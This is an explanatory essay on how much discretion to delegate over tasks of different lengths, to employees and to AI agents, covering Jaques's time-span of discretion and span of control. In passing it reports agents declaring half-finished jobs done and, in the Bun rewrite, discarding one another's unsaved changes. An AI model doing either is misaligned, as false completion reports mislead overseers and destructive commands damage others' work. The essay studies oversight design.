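# How much discretion to delegate for tasks of different lengths, in organisations and to AI agents

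## What does it mean to match discretion to the length of a task?

In delegation, one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the delegate) but still answers for the result. The principal must choose how much the delegate may decide without asking, and how long the work may go on before anyone checks it. Organisational researchers have studied both decisions for human delegates since the 1950s. The same decisions now arise with AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps to finish a task.

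A principal can decide how much freedom to give a delegate based on the length of the task, or decide how long a task to hand over based on the trust the delegate has earned. Whether either rule is sensible depends a good deal on what the principal means by length.

Suppose a firm keeps its customer accounts in a database whose maker will soon stop supporting it. The firm has to move the accounts, and the billing program that reads them, to a new database. The engineering manager estimates that a skilled engineer who has never seen the code would need 40 hours. In one version of the case, the manager gives the job to an employee who joined last month, and in the other, to an AI agent. The written instructions are the same in both versions, and the deadline is a week away.

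The manager now has to decide when to check the work next. Checking early takes little time, but there is little to see and it interrupts the employee. If the manager waits until the last day, all the work will be visible, but the employee may have spent four days building on a wrong decision made the first morning. With new staff, the manager usually checks at the end of each day.

### How an AI agent runs

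A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The harness is the software that connects the model to those tools. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the term for everything around the model: the control loop, tools, memory and error recovery.

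The harness passes the model its instructions and a record of the work so far. The model writes the next action, such as a command to list the tables in the old database. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the record, which it passes back to the model. This loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or stops to ask a question, a person interrupts, or the agent reaches a preset limit.

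A model can read only so much text at once (its context window), and a job of several days outgrows that limit. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) describe a workaround in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*. A clock repeatedly starts a fresh session, which reads files describing the state of the work, acts, updates the files and stops. Their agent ran for ten days over 211 such sessions, and a person attended to it once a day. So the delegate on a long task may be a series of short sessions, each of which, unlike a new employee, starts with only what earlier sessions wrote down.

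### Discretion, capability and access

Discretion is the set of choices a delegate may make without asking, within limits the principal sets. This distinction between choices and limits comes from research on jobs. *Measurement of Responsibility* (Laner, Crossman and Baker, 1969) restates it with the example of a foreman who sends a junior operator to buy a wrench. The foreman can prescribe the size, the price range, the make and even the route to the shop, and each instruction removes a choice. If he cannot say in advance which wrench will do, he must send someone more experienced or go himself.

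Someone can check objectively whether the delegate complied with the prescribed part of a job. The discretionary part has no such test, so the delegate's judgement has to be compared with what the principal expected. In the database case, the manager might prescribe that the old database stays untouched and that every existing test of the billing program still passes. The delegate would still use discretion to decide what to do with records that don't fit anywhere in the new database, whether an odd discount rule is a mistake or a promise to a customer, and when the work is good enough to stop.

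Principals often find out where the limits should lie only after work has begun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used AI agents to move 535,496 lines of code from one programming language (Zig) to another (Rust). The code was for Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, which Sumner created. About two minutes after he started the agents on the full set of 1,448 files, they began to run version-control commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved changes. He forbade those commands, which he had previously left to the agents' discretion, and restarted the work.

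Capability, meaning what the delegate is able to do, is separate from discretion. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement, which is close to discretion. They argue that developers can set it independently of capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can safely have a lot of it on a simple, well-defined task. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a high score is evidence that the agent can do the work but only weak evidence of how much it will decide alone.

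Access is what the surrounding systems allow the delegate to see and change. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, grade it in five levels. At the lowest level the agent works only on text that someone supplies. Further up it can read outside sources, then write drafts that a person can still amend. At the highest level it makes payments or files final records, which are hard to undo. They point out that approving an action doesn't make it easier to undo, so a payment that a manager signed off is as hard to reverse as one that nobody saw. They also argue that wide autonomy calls for narrower access, because fewer people are there to correct errors. This is a design argument without measurements, but it fits the database case well. The manager can let either delegate make every decision about the conversion on a copy of the accounts, and withhold the password needed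 to switch live billing over.

### Five quantities of time

The phrase "a week-long task" can refer to at least five quantities. The table gives each for the database case, with invented but plausible figures. The fault in the fourth row is a misreading of the discount for customers who pay quarterly.

| Quantity | What it measures | New employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | How long a skilled person would need | 40 hours | 40 hours |
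| Run time | How long the delegate works by the clock | 5 working days | 5 hours |
| Review interval | Time or amount of work between checks | 1 day | 1 day |
| Feedback delay | Time from a mistake to its first visible effect | 2 months | 2 months |
| Time-span of discretion | Target completion time of the longest task in the role | 3 months | 1 week |

Working time describes the task, so it is the same in both columns. It still depends on which skilled person we have in mind, since the engineer who wrote the billing program might need only ten hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates AI agents in working time. An agent's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. That length is the number of hours a skilled person with little or no prior context, such as a new hire, would need. People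 often misread the time horizon as how long an agent can run on its own.

An agent's run time can be much shorter than the time a person would need for the same task. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The table uses an assumed factor of eight, so one hour of run time covers eight hours of human work. A short run therefore doesn't show that the task was easy or that the agent was closely supervised. Anthropic also notes that a more capable model may finish the same work sooner.

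A manager who checks once a day sees the employee's work five times, the last time when it is finished, but sees the agent's work only once, after it is finished. To see the agent's work at the same stages, the manager would have to check every hour. With a person, spacing checks by hours is nearly the same as spacing them by amount of work, and managers have seldom had to choose between the two.

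Feedback delay depends on the mistake and on how people use the result. A misspelt column name stops the program at once. The misread discount stays hidden until the next quarterly invoices go out in two months, which is nearly 300 times as long as the agent's whole run. Using a faster delegate would not make the invoices go out sooner.

The last row shows a measure of jobs devised by the organisational consultant Elliott Jaques. He first based it on how long substandard judgement could go undetected, and later on target completion times. The employee's figure is three months because the role also includes a three-month project. The agent has only the migration, and its figure is a week because the measure uses the deadline rather than the actual finish time. Under the earlier definition, the discount fault would push that figure towards two months.

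The Bun translation gives real values for most of these. Sumner estimates the working time at about a year for three engineers who already know the code. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model he used. The run time was 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at the peak. At 2,000 hours per working year, Claude did an estimated 6,000 hours of human work in 264 hours of clock time. The review interval depended on the reviewer. Separate copies of Claude examined every change during the translation, and Sumner read outputs on most days.

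Mistakes on the same job took anywhere from minutes to weeks to show. The clash over version-control commands appeared in about two minutes. Sumner had also told the agents not to run Rust's build tool, because it was slow, so mistakes that the compiler would have caught stayed hidden until the translation was complete. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 hours. Sumner merged the new code after the full test suite passed on every platform, but 19 more faults then emerged. One affected only release builds, the version that users run. He had fixed all 19 by the time he published his account, eight weeks after the merge, but his count would miss any fault that takes longer than that to show.

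Even the working time is an unreliable measure of the task's length. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Translating 1,448 files is partly work of that kind, but getting the whole program to compile and pass its tests is not, since each repair can expose the next problem. No single agent had to keep track of three engineer-years of work, so a principal who took that figure as the length of the task would overestimate what the agents had shown they could do.

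### Two opposing forces

By Wednesday the employee knows things that the manager does not. For example, several hundred accounts may predate the current discount rules, and two reports may rely on an undocumented column. Nobody knew this on Monday, so the manager could not have included it in the instructions. A manager who wanted to decide each case would first have to spend hours learning what the employee has learnt. Longer tasks widen this gap in knowledge, which strengthens the case for leaving choices to whoever is doing the work.

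The same holds for an AI agent, which picks up such details as it reads code and runs commands but loses them more easily. If a session ends before the agent has written down why it treated the old accounts differently, the next session starts without the reason. Nijkamp and colleagues built their harness on the rule that nothing may exist only in the model's context, because long runs lose information this way. A manager who defers to the agent's better knowledge should make sure the agent still has access to it.

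Mistakes have more time to grow on a long task, which is a reason to include checks. Suppose the delegate misreads the quarterly discount on Monday, then builds the error into the conversion program and, on Tuesday, into the new tests for it. The tests pass because they contain the same error. Laner and colleagues write that if a subordinate finishes several tasks before a review, the manager may not discover that the first was slightly below standard until the fourth is half done. They add that poor quality usually comes to light later than slow pace, sometimes much later. A manager who watches only progress will therefore be comfortable with a delegate who works quickly but makes mistakes.

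That is a particular worry with AI agents because they work quickly. Chen and colleagues describe agents on long tasks losing track of an earlier decision, drifting from the goal and declaring a half-finished job done, none of which necessarily slows the work. Nijkamp and colleagues add that the summaries that keep a long run manageable also remove evidence from view, so a late check may have less evidence to use than an early one.

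A manager who has not followed the work is poorly placed to judge it on Friday, however much time they set aside. But some checks need little knowledge of how the delegate did the job. The manager could produce last quarter's invoices from both databases and compare the totals, which would expose the discount error in an afternoon. Sumner relied heavily on this sort of check. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from both the old program and the new one, so the same tests, with about a million assertions, could be run on both. They caught many faults but missed 19.

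The gap in knowledge and the damage from mistakes also build up over different periods. The agent stops learning when its work ends, after five hours. The harm from the misread discount starts only later and then grows with every invoice, whether or not anyone is still working on the migration. A check just before the new billing program goes live could use everything the agent found out and would still come before the first customer pays the wrong amount. Sumner left room for such a check when he merged the new code into Bun's main version after the tests passed but held back the release to users as a separate decision.

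## What is the time-span of discretion, and does the evidence support it?

Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst and consultant, developed the time-span of discretion in the 1950s at the Glacier Metal Company, which made engine bearings in north London. The research project there ran from 1948 to 1965. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Craddock and Koplowitz, 2005), written by two advocates of the resulting theory, describes Wilfred Brown, the company's chairman and managing director, as Jaques's active partner.

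The measure grew out of repeated arguments among Glacier's staff over who should earn more than whom, even though the firm had enlightened managers, according to Laner and colleagues. Glacier set wages by job evaluation, in which an assessor scores each job on factors such as skill, effort and responsibility and converts the total into money. This worked well enough in quiet periods but tended to fail in tense ones. Jaques also wanted one measure for the whole hierarchy, and job evaluation was seldom used above foreman because managers' work is hard to describe in standard terms.

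He could not directly count the choices a job leaves open. But he noticed that job holders and their supervisors both thought of discretion as the absence of anyone monitoring the work or stepping in, so he set out to measure how long that absence lasts. This assumes that discretion is proportional to the time a person is left alone, an assumption Laner and colleagues treat as a working hypothesis.

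### Two definitions

In *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956), Jaques defined the time-span of a job as how long marginally substandard discretion could continue before the manager noticed it. He called the moment of discovery the review point. The definition specifies marginally substandard discretion because gross failures come to light quickly in almost any job, whereas a manager notices work that is slightly too slow or careless only once the small shortfalls have added up.

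The *Time-Span Handbook* (1964) replaced the review point with the target completion time. A task's time-span became the interval between the day the manager assigns it and the day the manager wants it finished, regardless of when it actually ends. A role's time-span became that of its longest task.

The early definition depends on how well a workplace detects poor judgement. If Glacier had improved its inspections, faults would have surfaced sooner and the time-span of the affected jobs would have shrunk, even though the work was the same. The later definition depends only on what the manager has asked for, and it is much quicker to apply. The early method required data on at least two full cycles of a job's tasks, and Laner and colleagues note that one cycle of a vice-president's work can take five to seven years.

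Under either definition, the time-span is not the interval between checks. Managers told Laner and colleagues that they watched their departments more or less constantly, but the method doesn't count inspections made while a task is in progress. Only the finished result is supposed to show how good the judgement was. So a salesman who reports every three months doesn't necessarily have a time-span of three months, and a two-year project with weekly inspections still has a time-span of two years.

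Advocates often describe the measure more loosely. Craddock and Koplowitz write that the manager trusts the employee to work without further supervision for the whole time-span, and that checking too closely effectively shortens it. But they also expect employees to speak up as soon as they know that a result will differ from what the manager assigned. Under either version, a two-year time-span does not permit a principal to ignore the work for two years.

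### Measuring a job

The procedure differs for single-task and multiple-task roles. In a single-task role, the supervisor decides the order and timing of the tasks, and the job holder only balances pace against quality. In a multiple-task role, the job holder has several tasks open at once and decides which to start, interrupt or speed up.

In both cases the analyst first learns how the organisation works, explains the terms to the manager and lists the tasks in the role. Each task needs an objective and a time limit. "Train new operators" is too vague unless it specifies how many to train each year and to what standard.

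Laner and colleagues take a single-task example from Jaques's *Equitable Payment* (1961), about a clerk who checks invoices:

1. The analyst asks how many invoices the clerk should check in a day. The manager can't say, because some take seconds and others an hour or more. About 700 arrive each month.
2. The analyst suggests extreme figures and closes in. One a day is slow and a thousand is impossible. Five is very slow and fifty is very good. The manager settles on 30 to 35.
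3. Marginally substandard work is therefore 28 or 29 invoices a day.
4. The analyst works out when the manager would notice. After two working weeks the clerk has checked about 285 invoices instead of at least 300, which the manager may just notice. It would take another week or two to be sure enough to raise the matter.
5. The review point, and so the time-span, is about four working weeks.

By then the clerk is about 30 invoices behind, or a day's work. The first sign is often indirect, such as a complaint from a customer or another department. An analyst who overlooks such signs will overestimate the time-span.

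The later definition is hard to apply to this clerk. The time-span is about an hour if the task is one invoice, but a month if the task is the month's batch of 700. The work is the same in both cases, and the manager may never have thought of it in either way. Laner and colleagues found that target times for single-task roles were hard to establish and often looked arbitrary.

This method suits managers better. To assess a plant manager's role, the analyst would ask the manager's superior about regular work, development projects and the training of new subordinates. The analyst then finds a target date for each task by ruling out times that are too long or too short. *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations* (Worth and Brooks, 1983) quotes Jaques's example of a manager who wants a design "as quickly as he can". The manager laughs at the idea of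 ten years, rules out a few hours, thinks a year too long and settles on about six months.

The analyst then picks out the extended tasks, meaning those due later than every task before them, and takes the longest as the role's time-span. Jaques found that one plant manager had extended tasks of two, three and five years, so the time-span was five years. These tasks involved planning, new equipment and extensions to the plant. Laner and colleagues found that running a plant, which takes up most of such a manager's time, involved no extended task longer than a year and a half. If the superior forgot to mention the planning work, the measured time-span would be 70% too low.

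### The strata

Jaques also asked employees whom they went to when they were stuck. According to Craddock and Koplowitz, the answers showed who people's "real" managers were, and these managers' time-spans lay beyond certain fixed boundaries. Jaques concluded that every managerial hierarchy has natural layers, or strata, with boundaries at 3 months and at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 years.

He linked the strata to felt-fair pay, which is the pay a job holder says would be fair for the work, and to ways of solving problems. Ivanov's *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*, also written by an advocate, sets out four of these ways, which then repeat with more complex information. The table combines Ivanov's scheme with the boundaries and pay ratios that Craddock and Koplowitz give.

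| Stratum | Longest task in the role | Claimed way of solving problems | Felt-fair pay at the bottom of the stratum (stratum III = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 day to 3 months | Try one action, then another if it fails | 31 |
| II | 3 months to 1 year | Combine several actions | 55 |
| III | 1 to 2 years | Follow a chain in which each step enables the next | 100 |
| IV | 2 to 5 years | Run several chains together | 200 |
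| V | 5 to 10 years | As in I, with more complex information | 400 |
| VI | 10 to 20 years | As in II, with more complex information | 800 |
| VII | 20 to 50 years | As in III, with more complex information | 1,600 |

Under the theory, a manager should be exactly one stratum above the subordinate. Someone whose longest task takes six months works in stratum II and needs a manager whose longest task takes between one and two years. A supervisor with a nine-month time-span would be in the same stratum as the subordinate, and so would be unable to solve problems the subordinate couldn't. Worth and Brooks write that when the spacing is wrong, people can be expected to bypass their boss, not know who the real boss is, or feel that the chain of command is too long.

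Jaques believed that people fall into strata too, according to how far ahead they can plan and carry out work. In Ivanov's summary, this capability grows throughout life at an inborn rate, independent of education or social status. A person at the top of stratum II at age 20 should reach the top of stratum V by 70. On this view, organisations should match each person to a role in the same stratum.

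### Management as nested control loops

Laner and colleagues hoped to use time-spans to design large organisations, and outlined a model of management based on control theory. A control loop compares a result with a target and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does when it switches on the heating. A manager does the same when comparing a subordinate's output with what was expected and then intervening.

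In the model, these loops are nested. Each level sets work for the level below and reviews its progress. Each loop has a gain (how strongly it reacts to an error of a given size) and a lag (the delay in its response). Both depend on the organisation's objectives and on the time-spans at successive levels.

Suppose the invoice clerk has a supervisor, who reports to a head of accounts. The clerk can make up for a slow morning the same afternoon. The supervisor discovers a persistent shortfall after four weeks and moves some invoices to someone else. The head of accounts sees quarterly totals and decides how many clerks to employ. If the head hired another clerk every time a backlog appeared, the new clerk might arrive after the supervisor had cleared it, and the office would have too many staff. The higher level therefore has to react more slowly or make smaller changes than the level below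 it.

*Manual control models of industrial management* similarly treats managers as controllers who check at intervals and make quick forecasts of what will happen next. How often they check depends on how fast the plant changes. Figures that combine many activities respond more slowly than the activities themselves, so the interval between checks lengthens at each higher level.

Laner and colleagues' model offers an explanation other than inborn capability for long time-spans at the top of an organisation. A director may work with annual figures because a whole company's results take that long to show a trend. However, they proposed the model as theory and reported no measurements of gain or lag.

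### Can analysts measure it consistently?

Jaques's theory makes three claims that need separate evidence: that analysts can measure time-span consistently, that time-span tracks how much responsibility people feel they have, and that there are fixed strata with matching levels of human capability.

The most useful evidence on measurement comes from Laner and colleagues, who tried the method for 18 months in several industrial plants around San Francisco, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. They were interested in the theory but had not invented it. They agree with Jaques that the method is a true measurement because its results are in days and months, which mean the same to everyone, whereas job evaluation relies on subjective scores. Trained assessors still tend to agree on those scores, and a 1948 comparison of different companies' systems found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.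 (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.) The subjective method that time-span competes with is therefore already quite consistent.

Time-span measurement did badly on the shop floor, where equally competent analysts reached different time-spans for the same jobs. Laner and colleagues knew of no analyst who would defend even their own results for single-task roles with complete confidence. Analysts agreed much more on senior jobs, partly because Jaques allowed a wider margin of error there. Laner and colleagues estimated that his rounding rules amount to an error of about 20% in either direction.

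That is good enough to tell a clerk's job from a director's, but not to place a job near a boundary between strata. A job measured at 12 months could really be anywhere from about 10 to 14 months, and so in stratum II or stratum III. Overlooking a task can cause a larger error. Overlooking the plant manager's five-year task would move the role from stratum V to stratum III and cut the indicated fair pay by at least half.

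Solaas (2003), an advocate of the method, says that one analyst can usually measure a role in a few minutes. But the managers Laner and colleagues interviewed thought of work as a continuous flow and had to learn to describe it as separate tasks with end dates. The team came to believe that the manager was making the measurement during the interview, not just supplying facts for the analyst to use later.

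In the passage that Worth and Brooks quote, Jaques says that a manager who rejects ten years as absurd becomes aware of a target that he had assumed all along. But the analyst's questions could just as well have created the target. Jaques's early method offered some protection against this, because the analyst also had to interview the job holder and reconcile the two accounts. The later method made that interview optional. Laner and colleagues thought this was a mistake and concluded that the earlier, slower versions showed more promise.

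### Does it track how much responsibility people feel?

Researchers have mostly tested this claim through felt-fair pay, which is the pay people think they deserve for their work. The argument is that if people sense how much responsibility their work carries, those with longer time-spans should think they deserve more, whatever their occupation.

Craddock's *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography* (2014) collects the results. Craddock supports the theory, and his summaries are often the most accessible record of old dissertations. He lists figures from Jaques himself, Atchison, Richardson, Krimpas, Miller, Gould, Boals, and Carraher and Chait, and lower ones from Cameron and Theocarakis. All of these studies compared existing jobs, generally using interviews or questionnaires.

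| Study | Sample | Correlation between time-span and felt-fair pay |
|---|---|---|
| Atchison, 1965 | 108 scientists, engineers and mathematicians at two US Navy research sites | 0.90 |
| Jaques, 1969 | 70 Glacier staff, from general manager to hourly workers | 0.90 (0.94 in a later account) |
| Richardson, 1971 | 180 middle managers at Honeywell | 0.86 |
| Miller, 1973 | 40 academic librarians | 0.84 |
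| Krimpas, 1975 | 125 staff in 10 British organisations, from middle managers to hourly workers | 0.84 |
| Gould, 1984 | 37 academic library staff | 0.95 |
| Boals, 1985 | 55 public library staff | 0.91 |
| Carraher and Chait, 1999 | 42 business school staff and 109 non-supervisory employees | 0.86 |
| Cameron, 1976 | 185 British employees below managerial level | 0.32 |
| Theocarakis, 1990 | 46 staff from one of Krimpas's firms, nearly all in stratum I | 0.38 |

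Craddock gives an average correlation of 0.89 over nine studies, but this excludes the low results, which he puts in a separate table. One of his entries has a sample of 195, which appears to combine Jaques's 70 people with Krimpas's 125, so he counts them twice. His figure for Carraher and Chait is a multiple correlation, which reflects several predictors at once. In that study, time-span accounted for 35% of the variation in felt-fair pay, which on its own would correspond to a correlation of about 0.6.

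The best-known of these studies is Richardson's *Fair Pay and Work* (1971). His publisher called it a "scientifically controlled experiment" that provided "dramatic evidence" for Jaques. Its sample is among the largest, and it took place at an American company that had no part in developing the theory. But a correlation across existing jobs can't show that time-span makes a given level of pay feel fair. The book's London edition also appeared in a series devoted to the Glacier Project, so Jaques's supporters had a stake in its success.

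The main challenge came from Cameron's *Felt fair pay* (1976), a research paper for Britain's Department of Employment. Cameron re-analysed the British data with a straight-line method and got a correlation of 0.59, whereas Krimpas had got 0.84 using a curve. Craddock suspects that Cameron counted some jobs twice. Theocarakis later re-analysed Krimpas's data and got 0.97. The three analysts got such different results from largely the same data that none of their figures should be given much weight until someone re-examines the original records.

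Cameron's own survey of employees below managerial level is more informative. Its correlation of 0.32 means that time-span accounts for about 10% of the variation in felt-fair pay, compared with about 74% at Richardson's 0.86. Part of the drop is statistical, because correlations tend to shrink when a sample covers a narrow range. Height, for example, predicts weight less well among people of nearly the same height. Craddock rightly makes this point in the theory's defence, but it also means that the high figures come partly from comparing people at very different levels, where almost any measure of seniority would predict felt-fair pay well.

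His own averages allow a rough check on how much rank explains. He puts the correlation between time-span and rank at 0.87, and between rank and felt-fair pay at 0.915. If rank were the only link between time-span and felt-fair pay, they would still correlate at 0.87 × 0.915, or about 0.80. Holding rank constant in the usual way gives

(0.89 − 0.796) ÷ √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.915²)) ≈ 0.47.

The averages come from different samples, and the one for rank and felt-fair pay comes from only two studies, which relied heavily on college students. But a moderate remaining correlation broadly matches what Cameron and Theocarakis found near the bottom of the hierarchy. Time-span is probably related to felt responsibility even after accounting for rank, though much less strongly than 0.89 suggests.

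The evidence may also be circular, because people know roughly what their jobs pay and that may shape what they call fair. In Miller's study, felt-fair pay and actual pay correlated at 0.80. In a small study by Kvålseth, time-span correlated with actual pay at 0.96. Defenders reply that people in different occupations and countries name similar amounts as fair pay when their time-spans are similar. Laner and colleagues accept this as real support, since one company's pay scale could not easily produce it. Craddock and Koplowitz add that private companies in 25 countries have done over 100 more studies with consistent results, but these remain confidential and so can't settle the matter.

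Jaques also claimed too much precision. He expected people doing equal work to name amounts of fair pay within 5% of one another. When Milkovich and Campbell surveyed 167 keypunch operators in 1972, the amounts named had a standard deviation of 12.8% of average pay. The researchers assumed that operators with the same job title had equal time-spans, so the study tests the claimed precision better than it tests time-span itself.

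Glacier's own workers refused to let time-span replace collective bargaining over wages, and would not even try it in place of job evaluation. Some supporters of time-span attributed this to fear of change. Laner and colleagues found that explanation partisan and thought it more likely that wage earners also wanted pay to reflect physical effort, qualifications and experience. They expected time-span to do better in managerial jobs, where people more readily accept judgement as the main part of the work.

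### Do fixed strata exist?

Time-span generally rises with rank. In studies of the Canadian forces in the 1970s, Hansen found an association of 0.96 at an air base, 0.84 at an army base and 0.74 in naval units. The samples ranged from 95 to 130 people and covered ranks from private to major or lieutenant colonel. Cameron considered the air force study unreliable. Even if all three results are right, they show only that higher ranks have longer tasks, which would be true whether time-span rose smoothly or in steps. To show that strata exist, researchers would need to find time-spans clustering between Jaques's boundaries, with few jobs near the boundaries.

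Worth and Brooks, two US officers who had observed Jaques's interviewing technique, looked for the strata directly by asking US Army and Coast Guard commanders about the longest task at three levels of command. Jaques's scheme puts an army company in stratum II, a battalion in III and a brigade in IV. The most common answers were three months, one year and two years, exactly the lower boundaries of those strata.

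A simpler explanation for this striking agreement is that the answers may reflect the accounting calendar more than any natural layer of human organisation. The longest task for company commanders was managing a supply fund, which ran by the quarter, and all their other tasks took two or three weeks. Battalion commanders' longest tasks came from annual directives. If the army had budgeted by the month, the same company commander would have fallen into stratum I.

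The commanders also said they worried more about tank gunnery and readiness for combat than about their longest tasks, and they saw the longer peacetime tasks as housekeeping. This fits poorly with a theory in which the longest task determines the level of responsibility. Worth and Brooks attributed the short time-spans to preparation for war, which Jaques had predicted would compress them. They described their work as a pilot study and recommended a much larger one before anyone applied the theory.

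The army did apply some of Jaques's theory. According to the GO Society's *Use of Requisite Organization Since 1978*, General Maxwell Thurman used its principles to restructure the headquarters of the army's training command, so that generals would do generals' work. The society promotes the theory, and Thurman's support shows that he found it useful, not that the boundaries between levels are in the right places.

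Some of the evidence about individual capability comes from laboratory experiments by John Isaac, which Ivanov describes. Isaac gave more than 500 people problems of the same difficulty, and in some experiments he increased the flow of information until their performance collapsed. The results formed several separate peaks instead of one smooth curve, which Isaac took as evidence of distinct levels of development. This supports the idea of steps in ability on those problems, but it doesn't connect the steps to tasks of three months or two years.

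Ivanov presents Isaac as independent of Jaques, but his bibliography lists a 1978 book on this subject by Jaques, Gibson and Isaac. He also cites a 1988 US Army study by Gillian Stamp, which found distinct levels of work and predictable growth in ability. Stamp was a colleague of Jaques at Brunel University and founded a consultancy based on related ideas. The theory is therefore short of tests by people with no stake in the result, although neither connection makes the findings wrong.

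Paul Goodman's 1966 dissertation is the most prominent negative result, although it did not measure felt-fair pay or the time-span of jobs. Goodman studied 141 people, from foremen to a general manager, and measured how much they lived for the future and how far ahead they thought. These measures correlated with level in the organisation at only 0.10 and 0.20, which is a problem for the idea that people with longer horizons occupy higher roles. Craddock replies that the correlations rose to 0.75 and 0.91 when Goodman used Jaques's definition of level, and that Goodman abandoned his original conclusion in 1973. Such a large increase needs explaining, and some of it is circular if Jaques's way of assigning levels already takes time into account.

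Other studies have examined whether capability affects outcomes. Ivanov reports that King found that family businesses' performance after a change of leader was related to the difference in capability between the old and new leaders. Brause rated the stratum of US presidential candidates from their debates and found that the higher-rated candidate won five of seven elections. In the other two, the candidates were rated equal and the younger one won. This is a weak test, because there were only seven elections and a rater who already knows the result may judge the winner's arguments to be more complex.

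Craddock cites a study by Capelle in which 23% of employees were too capable for their roles and 26% not capable enough, and he blames personnel departments. But if about half of all staff are in the wrong stratum and their organisations still function, either matching people to roles matters less than the theory says or the assessments are inaccurate. Some of Ivanov's predictions don't help to settle this, because a company with an underqualified chief executive may lose staff, dismiss the executive or shrink, and any of these would count in the theory's favour. He also suggests a sharper test, whether a company's share price rises when it appoints a chief executive from a higher stratum than the previous one.

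Critics have also attacked the theory as a justification for hierarchy. Craddock and Koplowitz record accusations of authoritarianism and even fascism, and respond that Jaques and Brown condemned existing hierarchies as dysfunctional. Under the theory, managers are accountable for the results of the system they design, while employees are accountable only for their judgement and effort. Craddock and Koplowitz also point out that Brown championed employee participation, and that Jaques's motives have no bearing on whether his measurements are correct.

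That defence works for the measurement of jobs but less well for inborn capability, where the evidence is weakest and some supporters draw the largest conclusions. Ivanov argues that modern democracy rests on a mistaken belief in equal capability, and reports Jaques's view that the leader of a major country should be at least in stratum VII. Comparing two jobs by their longest tasks doesn't require accepting any of this, because a target completion date is a property of the work rather than of the person doing it.

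## How many delegates can one supervisor oversee?

A supervisor's span of control, the number of delegates who report directly to them, limits how closely they can check each delegate's work. In a 40-hour week, a supervisor can give five subordinates a full day each, or fifty subordinates 48 minutes each. But wider spans are cheaper because they require fewer supervisors. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, calculate that an organisation with 600 production workers needs 202 supervisors in five layers if each oversees four people, but only 150 in four layers if each oversees five.

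### The search for a single number

Early writers on management hoped to find one number that would suit almost any organisation. The British general Sir Ian Hamilton suggested in 1921 that most people could handle three to six subordinates, with the smaller groups near the top. The management consultant V. A. Graicunas then tried to derive the limit mathematically in a chapter of *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937).

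Graicunas argued that supervisors underestimate their load because they count only their subordinates. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone and also with the two together, when each may behave differently. He must also keep in mind what Dick and Harry think of each other if they have to work together in his absence. For *n* subordinates, Graicunas counted

n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

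possible relationships. This is the sum of *n* one-to-one relationships, *n*(*n* − 1) between subordinates, and *n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) between the supervisor and a subordinate in the company of others.

| Subordinates | One-to-one | Between subordinates | In groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 |
| 12 | 12 | 132 | 24,564 | 24,708 |

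A fifth subordinate adds a quarter to the workforce but more than doubles the number of relationships. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor should have at most five subordinates, and probably only four.

That limit comes from Graicunas's assumption about how many relationships a supervisor can watch, not from his formula. He chose 12 between subordinates and 28 in groups, which are the formula's figures for four subordinates. If he had chosen 30 and 186, the limit would have been six. He also counted every possible relationship, whether or not it took up the supervisor's time. A supervisor with twelve subordinates does not attend to all 24,708 relationships the formula counts, because most of the possible groups never meet.

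Graicunas allowed an exception to his formula for routine work, where people have little to do with one another. His example was a British infantry division in the First World War, whose general had six direct subordinates. Three of them commanded similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other, so the general's load was lighter than the formula implied.

Lyndall Urwick, who co-edited the book, still insisted in 1956 on a maximum of five or six subordinates "whose work interlocks". By then, some successful organisations had far wider spans. In *The Structuring of Organizations*, Mintzberg mentions a vice-president at the retailer Sears, Roebuck with 44 senior executives reporting to him, and the Bank of America, where more than 600 branches reported directly to headquarters. Urwick's limit may not apply to the bank, since its branches worked separately, but Mintzberg doubts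 that the same is true of every such case.

Herbert Simon had already attacked principles of this kind in 1946 for being ambiguous and giving managers contradictory advice. Luther Gulick, the book's other editor, had been more cautious than Urwick from the start. He thought the right span depended on how varied the work was, how stable the organisation was and how many buildings it occupied. He also said nobody had studied the question well enough to give a final answer.

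### Spans in factories, airports and schools

In the mid-1950s Joan Woodward's team visited about half the manufacturing firms in one region of England, spending half a day to a week at each. As Mintzberg recounts, they recorded how many people managers supervised at several levels and grouped the firms by how they made their products.

| Type of production | Example | Average workers per first-line supervisor | Average number reporting to the chief executive |
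|---|---|---|---|
| Unit and small-batch | Equipment made to a customer's order | 23 | 4 |
| Mass | Goods from an assembly line | 48 | 7 |
| Process | Chemicals made in a continuous flow | 13 | 10 |

Mintzberg attributes the wide spans of control in mass production to standardisation. Specialists have already worked out how to do each job, so the supervisor has few decisions left to make. In process plants the machinery does the routine work, and the few remaining staff are mostly skilled people who maintain it and deal with faults. He expects spans to narrow wherever people must keep adjusting to one another's work.

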